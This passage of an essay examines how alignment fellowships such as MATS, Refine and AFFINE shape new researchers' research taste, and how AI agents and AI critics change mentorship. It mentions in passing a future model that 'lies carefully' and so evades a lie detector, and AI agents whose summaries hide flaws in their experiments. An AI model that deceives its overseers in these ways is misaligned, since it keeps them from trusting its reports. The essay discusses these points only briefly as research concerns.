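Papers are a more objective measure than ratings, but they don't show who chose the research question. A commenter on MATS's review of its summer 2023 programme pointed out that a fellow whose mentor handed over ready-made projects might produce excellent work without having to come up with ideas or decide between directions. Around a quarter of that summer's fellows reported total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between.

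In the same discussion, one of the organisers said that producing good research and becoming a better researcher sometimes conflict. Some mentors play down output and encourage fellows to change direction often, so that they develop better taste. Nanda's short sprints work similarly. A fellow who takes this advice may choose five or six problems in a summer and have nothing to publish.

Frequent pivoting can make it harder for fellows to publish. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment than at the start. The next winter the number fell during the programme, which MATS thought was because fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of pivoting repeatedly. Over 60% still called it an obstacle when they left. The winter fellows may have been easier to employ, but if frequent pivoting develops research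 taste, they had less opportunity to develop it.

### Where the alumni went

The newest figure is from December 2026, when MATS reported on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In a June announcement, MATS (2026) gave a figure of 80% for alumni who finished before 2025. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show a decline.

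Other fellowships seem to do about as well at keeping people in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine programmes and estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. He called this a rough indication because he had judged quickly who counted and his data covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. If he is roughly right, retention doesn't help much in judging which design is better, because the nine programmes differ a lot. Some concentrate on research, while others mainly place people in jobs.

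The number of founders is the closest thing to a count of alumni who set their own agendas. MATS said in its June announcement that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS named Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex among the organisations its alumni had started. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said there that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

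But a founder may be extending an existing agenda with a new team. When Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field needs many more new organisations, one commenter agreed that people should build things but worried that the usual advice to founders leads to "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". The count also leaves out people who set an agenda inside an existing organisation, as Nanda does at DeepMind. Kidd said in the discussion that MATS places researchers "predominantly as 'Iterators'", who usually work within somebody else's agenda.

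In an older MATS survey, from 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programmes responded, 46% of the total. Of these, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 49% were working or interning on alignment. Because more than half of the alumni didn't respond, the true share of independent researchers could have been anywhere from 13%, if none of the others were independent, to 67%, if all of them were. "Independent" here means only that a researcher has no employer, so it could include someone living on a grant and extending a former mentor's agenda.

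Several respondents had started organisations to pursue a particular agenda, though MATS didn't report how many. One wrote that the most valuable part of the programme was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Polanyi might have seen this as apprenticeship working properly, while Shimi would probably have seen it as the problem.

An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey covers 106 people, who chose to respond and were probably more successful than average. When they explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So alumni who credit MATS with their success often mean that it helped them get hired. The analysis does not report how many choose their own research direction.

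### Refine's 0 out of 5

Shimi set Refine the much harder goal of producing researchers with "their own radically different agendas". A few weeks after its five participants finished in 2022, he reported in *What I Learned Running Refine* that none had met it. Two were pursuing their own research ideas that weren't radically different from established approaches, and a third was still developing one. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

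Refine did well on the kind of measure MATS uses. All five participants said they would highly recommend it and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several established researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. Nobody has applied Shimi's standard to MATS, and when a commenter asked him whether MATS or similar programmes had comparable statistics, he knew of none.

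Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the goal hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities that already supplied much of the field, so his recruits were alike in many ways. He was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist there. He had also wanted people who were eager to start, could cope with the hardships of independent research, had their own ideas and could learn from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

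The third fault was in the programme itself, where participants spent much of their time discussing two of Shimi's own ideas about alignment and how to study it. So although Refine had no agenda to extend, its participants still learned a good deal of Shimi's framing. He thought he should have begun with a quick tour of existing research and had participants look for holes in models of alignment, much as Benson-Tilsen recommends.

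Refine's standard was arguably too harsh and the programme too short. Shimi hoped to produce more people like Wentworth, but few researchers at any stage have an agenda that differs radically from everyone else's. Participants had three months and a few weeks, while even Krebs, after four years under Warburg, took another four to find his cycle.

Five people are also too few to show much. If the programme worked for 20% of participants, there would still be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five succeeded. Even a programme that worked for 45% would have no successes among five people about one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that Refine didn't work for most people within months, but it can't show whether the approach is worse than apprenticeship.

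Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to invent new agendas. That approach leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires, and he thought his own team at Conjecture should work on that directly. He was happy to leave training to MATS. Kidd nevertheless called for more "agenda incubators like Refine" in *AI safety undervalues founders*.

### A month without output

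AFFINE, a more recent attempt, began with a month-long residential seminar for 30 people on the hardest theoretical problems of alignment. The organisers believe that newcomers who must produce visible results within months have to accept a framing too early. They also think good mentors are scarce and that working under one discourages the initiative a future leader needs. Experienced researchers, including Ngo and Kulveit, gave talks and personal guidance, but participants learned most from one another. An app let them list topics they were willing to explain so others could book a session.

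According to AFFINE's retrospective, the organisers had unexpected difficulty convincing participants that nobody would judge them on output. Participants kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or anything they could make much progress on in a month.

That instruction seems to have helped, but it also framed the task, so a participant who concluded that the best next step was a small experiment would have been going against the seminar's purpose. Newcomers can evidently defer to the people who run a programme even without a mentor to please.

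The organisers most wanted participants to think freely. They believe they succeeded but say they can't measure it. A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. MATS's winter 2023–24 fellows gave their own programme 9.2 for how strongly they would recommend it. The two programmes have nearly opposite designs, so the similar scores suggest that people enjoy spending a month or more among clever colleagues who care about the same problem.

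For future seminars, the organisers plan to schedule fewer activities, leave participants more time to think and give each one a mentor as a point of contact. But like Shimi, they also want to teach the hard problems more deliberately at the start.

PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, addresses the recruitment problem Shimi described. He credited it with recruiting a more varied group than his own, though it also had trouble attracting social scientists. Clay's dataset includes 31 PIBBSS profiles, and 3 of those people went on to another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 from MATS. These counts don't show whether people who arrive with a framing from biology or philosophy keep it or adopt the one common in alignment.

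### What employers learn from a three-month project

Employers have a practical reason to care whether a former fellow can work without a mentor. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and didn't report how many people held each view.

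The interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They reported that a three-month fellowship project is often too short for employers to tell whether a researcher can work independently or executes well only under close supervision. If so, counting finished projects won't show how many fellows can work independently.

Mentors' ratings don't separate research taste from execution well. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, examined how mentors in four cohorts scored fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. None of the scores was for choosing problems. A single factor, which amounts to the mentor's overall impression, explained 60 to 69% of the variation in each cohort, so a fellow who executed an assigned project very well would probably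 get high marks for everything.

Some interviewees wanted to observe candidates for longer, while others suggested trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A four-week trial could work well for hiring someone to run experiments on an established agenda, which is the kind of hire MATS found most technical teams were looking for. But teams would learn even less from it than from a fellowship about whether the person can choose a problem.

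The interviewees also asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as taste and independence. They rely most on having worked with a candidate or on the opinion of a colleague they trust. The mentor's opinion therefore matters long after the fellowship ends, which gives fellows another reason to avoid problems the mentor thinks are a waste of time.

### The comparison nobody has run

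Nobody has yet trained some applicants on a mentor's agenda and similar applicants to find their own questions, then compared the problems they chose years later. MATS could do this by randomly assigning applicants who would accept either kind of place. Both groups would need the same funding, office and programme length, and the second would need experienced people to criticise its ideas so that the experiment didn't just compare having help with having none.

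Three years later, judges would assess the problems each participant had chosen, without knowing which training that person had received. They would also need to see the alternatives each person had turned down, so participants would have to keep a record of them. The judges should come from several schools of research, because a panel of MATS mentors might prefer whatever most resembled their own agendas. They would need far more time for each proposal than Baig and colleagues allowed. People who had left research should still be counted, because otherwise a programme that drove out everyone but the most gifted would look excellent.

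The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other chose problems the judges consider excellent, an experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. That is nearly five cohorts the size of MATS's summer 2026 programme. If the shares were 10% and 30%, about 62 people in each group would be enough, or roughly one cohort.

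MATS could use its existing records to identify which summer 2023 fellows had total creative control and which had assigned projects, then compare what the two groups have chosen to work on since. This would cost much less than collecting new data, but the comparison could be misleading because mentors may have given more freedom to fellows who already had good judgement.

Scores from MATS's research taste test would help too. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants took the test for the summer 2026 programme, which had around 120 places. So far the analysis has compared their scores with mentors' preferences. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examined how often a composite score for research experience, technical ability and soft skills was higher for an applicant whom mentors had ranked than for one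 they hadn't. Adding the more useful half of the taste test improved that rate by about 5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

That comparison shows whether the test picks the applicants mentors like, but not whether those applicants choose good problems. To find out, MATS could follow both accepted and rejected applicants, using the 2026 scores to match those who started with similar taste. This would help show what the fellowship adds, but not whether a different kind of fellowship would add more. To test that, MATS would have to assign fellows at random to different kinds of fellowship. If it did so for the summer 2027 cohort, which finishes on 20 August, a three-year follow-up would be ready in late 2030.

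## Whether apprenticeship still teaches taste when AI does the junior work

Shevlane advised newcomers to offer senior researchers their time and to be willing to do tedious work. AI agents (models that write code, run it and act on the results) now do much of that work. A mentor who wants one comparison repeated on ten models can have an agent do it overnight. Newcomers may therefore miss the practice that taught earlier apprentices, and mentors may have less reason to take them on.

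The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected automation to reduce demand over two to five years for junior people to carry out technical work, and to increase demand for people with research taste and strategic judgement who can direct AI systems. Technical teams still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who start new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. Teichman added in the comments that the labs were looking for a mixture of the two or, at a minimum, Iterators with "extreme research taste". He also said that MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up, so it is hard to know how much to trust these forecasts.

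The interviewees had already noticed that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools because they spotted and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Employers therefore want people who can judge an agent's work, but today's senior engineers presumably learned to do that by doing the work themselves.

AI agents also change mentors' incentives. In Garicano and Rayo's model, an expert delays training because a half-trained novice's work is valuable. If agents do that work, a mentor gains less by delaying a fellow's training, but also gains less by accepting a fellow. A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 wrote in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that mentors take part because they like mentoring or want research done that they couldn't otherwise do. Agents can do that extra research, so fellowships may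 come to depend more on mentors who like teaching.

### Choosing an experiment when someone else has chosen the problem

AI systems have also become good at part of what apprentices are trying to learn. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, and the goal is to get the best possible score. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports back. The model then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

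Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and kept the best human attempt at each. The experts had spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand, and couldn't use AI to design their experiments. If the best expert needed 40 chip hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

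TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. If taste were as general in AI models as Nanda thinks it is in people, models that choose experiments this well should soon choose problems well too. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a gap between the two skills in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, then had graders blindly compare the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading figure in the field. The graders preferred the research designs of almost all the 2026 models to Snyder's, but often found the models' questions much less valuable. But the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better, so it is unclear what a model would have to learn to improve.

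Experts were still better at deciding what a result meant. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A mentor can teach the habit of measuring this variation in an afternoon, and the newcomer can use it on an agent's results as well as their own.

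### What surgical trainees lost

Surgery shows what can happen when a machine makes the apprentice unnecessary. A traditional open operation usually needs four hands, so a surgeon has to involve a trainee, who gradually takes over more of the work. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control all four arms from a console while the trainee watches from another.

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matthew Beane compared robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals over two years, then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. His article *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators* says he watched 94 operations at the first five, lasting 478 hours in total. Trainees usually learn by taking on a growing share of the work, which still succeeded in open surgery but failed with the robot. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes his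 estimate that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". Surgeons could have given them the controls, but that makes an operation slower and so riskier for the patient.

Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did so by bending the rules. Some specialised in robotics early and neglected their general training. Some practised with simulators and videos, and one of them watched an hour-long recording about 200 times. Others found places where they could operate at the edge of their ability with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Beane thought they learned from the struggle.

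An alignment newcomer who watches a mentor direct agents is in much the same position as the trainee at the second console. A fellow who masters one agenda's tools and never learns how other researchers see the field resembles the trainees who specialised early. But a fellow's bad choice wastes some computing time and puts no patient at risk, so a mentor can let the fellow make it. Fellows can also direct agents on their own, whereas Beane's trainees couldn't operate on patients outside the hospital. His findings are therefore a warning mainly for teams in which senior researchers make all the decisions because agents have removed the need to share them.

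### Which work can a newcomer hand over?

Even newcomers who direct their own agents may learn less than they would by doing the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

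Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four participants who simply had it write the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and handled errors themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been better programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments, in which AI help can improve immediate performance while later unaided performance stays flat or falls, depending on how the interaction is designed.

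Forgetting how to use Trio may not matter much to someone whose agents will write all their Trio code. A newcomer who wants research taste has more reason to keep making the research decisions themselves. Kantamneni and Engels had to understand their comparison to see that it favoured SAEs, but they didn't have to type the code. A fellow could let an agent build such a comparison and still predict the result, read the data and decide whether the test was fair. If the fellow also asks the agent what to run next and whether the result is interesting, there is little left to practise. Fellows will be more tempted to ask as agents get better at these decisions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone.

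The MATS fellow found that supervising agents takes a lot of attention. The fellow could manage two Claude agents working on separate experiments, but with four, all of the experiments had critical logical flaws because one person couldn't keep them all in mind. Claude also made mistakes that would mislead anyone who read only its summaries. When asked to arrange a blind review of some data, it often put the name of the behaviour in the filename, so the reviewer already knew the answer. These were models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but noticing such a flaw is good practice in judging experiments.

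Newcomers who hand their work to AI also become harder to teach, because mentors rely on that work to see what a newcomer has understood. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers to open-source software with experienced mentors. It draws on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators and on the mentors' mailing list. One mentor had accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to run basic commands. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors spent more time checking and less time teaching, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up.

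Some mentors responded by asking newcomers to explain their choices and how they had checked them. These questions tested the newcomers' understanding of the work and also taught them something. Nanda's exercise of paraphrasing a mentor's reasoning works similarly, but an AI model can now write a good paraphrase, so the newcomer should probably do it aloud. A mentor and fellow have perhaps an hour a week together, so they can't spend much of it working out whether the fellow or the AI did the thinking.

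### Testing more of one's own ideas

Having agents do the execution could instead make mentors less necessary. One reason to rely on mentors is that a newcomer sees the outcomes of only a few projects a year. If agents can run the projects, the newcomer can try more ideas and learn from what happens. In the survey reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% of the accounts from 331 Microsoft developers concerned work that had previously been beyond their reach. Developers' accounts of what they managed to build don't show whether it was worth building.

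Suppose a six-month project consists of four months of building and running experiments and two months of thinking, reading and interpreting. If AI agents do the building and running ten times faster but the thinking takes as long as before, the project takes 2.4 months, and the newcomer finishes five a year instead of two. In the earlier model of a biased mentor, the mentor's opinion was worth about four of the newcomer's own projects, which would now take under ten months instead of two years. Quick, small tests would be less informative than full projects. If each had twice the random error, it would take about 16 of them to match the mentor's opinion.

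Money may be less of a constraint than attention. The MATS fellow reported a computing budget of $1,000 per fellow per week, due to double for the next cohort. The doubled budget would total $24,000 over 12 weeks, enough for about 85 attempts at the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run in TasteVal, or seven a week. Few people could think carefully about seven investigations a week. The fellow also learned to use 32 chips for half an hour instead of two chips for eight hours, which takes the same 16 chip hours but gives an answer the same day instead of the next morning.

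Running more tests helps most when a question has a clear and relevant score. An agent can test whether a new classifier catches unfamiliar jailbreaks, or whether an SAE beats a simple probe. A fellow who doubts the premise of a mentor's agenda might therefore be able to test it in the first few weeks, before building a career on it. Pert had a similar advantage when she could check Snyder's judgement in days.

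The work gets harder when the researcher also has to decide what to measure. In four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models made their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. A fellow who has learned to judge SAEs by reconstruction could make the same kind of mistake, just as easily with a hundred experiments as with two.

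Some alignment questions have no hidden score. Running a lie detector on a thousand more models that lie openly won't show whether it would catch a more capable model that lies carefully. In theoretical work, a newcomer to agent foundations may get a proof or a counterexample quickly, because AI systems now solve very hard open problems in mathematics. But a proof about an idealised agent can't show that its definition of a goal fits the AI systems people will build.

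This difference could strengthen the selection Wentworth complained about. If agents let Bob finish five debate projects a year while Carol is still looking for a place to start, funders will have even more results from Bob to reward. Carol could use agents to rule out bad approaches sooner, but she would still need funding for a year that might produce only failures.

### AI systems as critics

Newcomers can also ask an AI model to rate their ideas as often as they like. The benchmark by Baig and colleagues showed that models are still weak substitutes for experienced researchers in judging safety proposals. But a model can give useful criticism without excellent taste, such as pointing out that a sentence is ambiguous or that somebody has already run the experiment. That can leave the mentor more time for harder questions.

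Researchers can train models to judge ideas better, but the models learn from the field's past choices. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on management journals' publication decisions. The trained models judged research pitches better than 11 leading general-purpose models, which barely beat chance. A critic trained the same way on alignment decisions from 2024 would probably have rated SAE projects highly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores AI proposals by how closely they match what researchers later published, and found that models matched a field's broad directions much better than its concrete approaches. By that standard, a model scores well by predicting what the field will do, even when the field is about to make a mistake.

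An AI critic's errors could also spread further than any one mentor's. Suppose ten newcomers have the same strange but excellent idea, and each takes it to a different mentor who has a 50% chance of dismissing it. If the mentors judge independently, the chance that all ten dismiss it is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). If the newcomers all ask the same model, which also has a 50% chance of dismissing the idea, and get the same verdict, the chance that all ten are turned away is one in two. In practice the mentors' errors would be correlated and the model's answers would vary with the wording, so the gap would be smaller. There is little direct evidence yet on whether AI critics are narrowing what researchers work on.

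Newcomers can reduce this risk by asking a model for arguments instead of scores. For Olah's exercise of arguing for a neighbouring school of research, a model can draft the case in a minute, and a fellow can bring the best objection to someone from that school. The fellow can also use a model to look for faults in the mentor's agenda before raising them with the mentor, whose endorsement they need.
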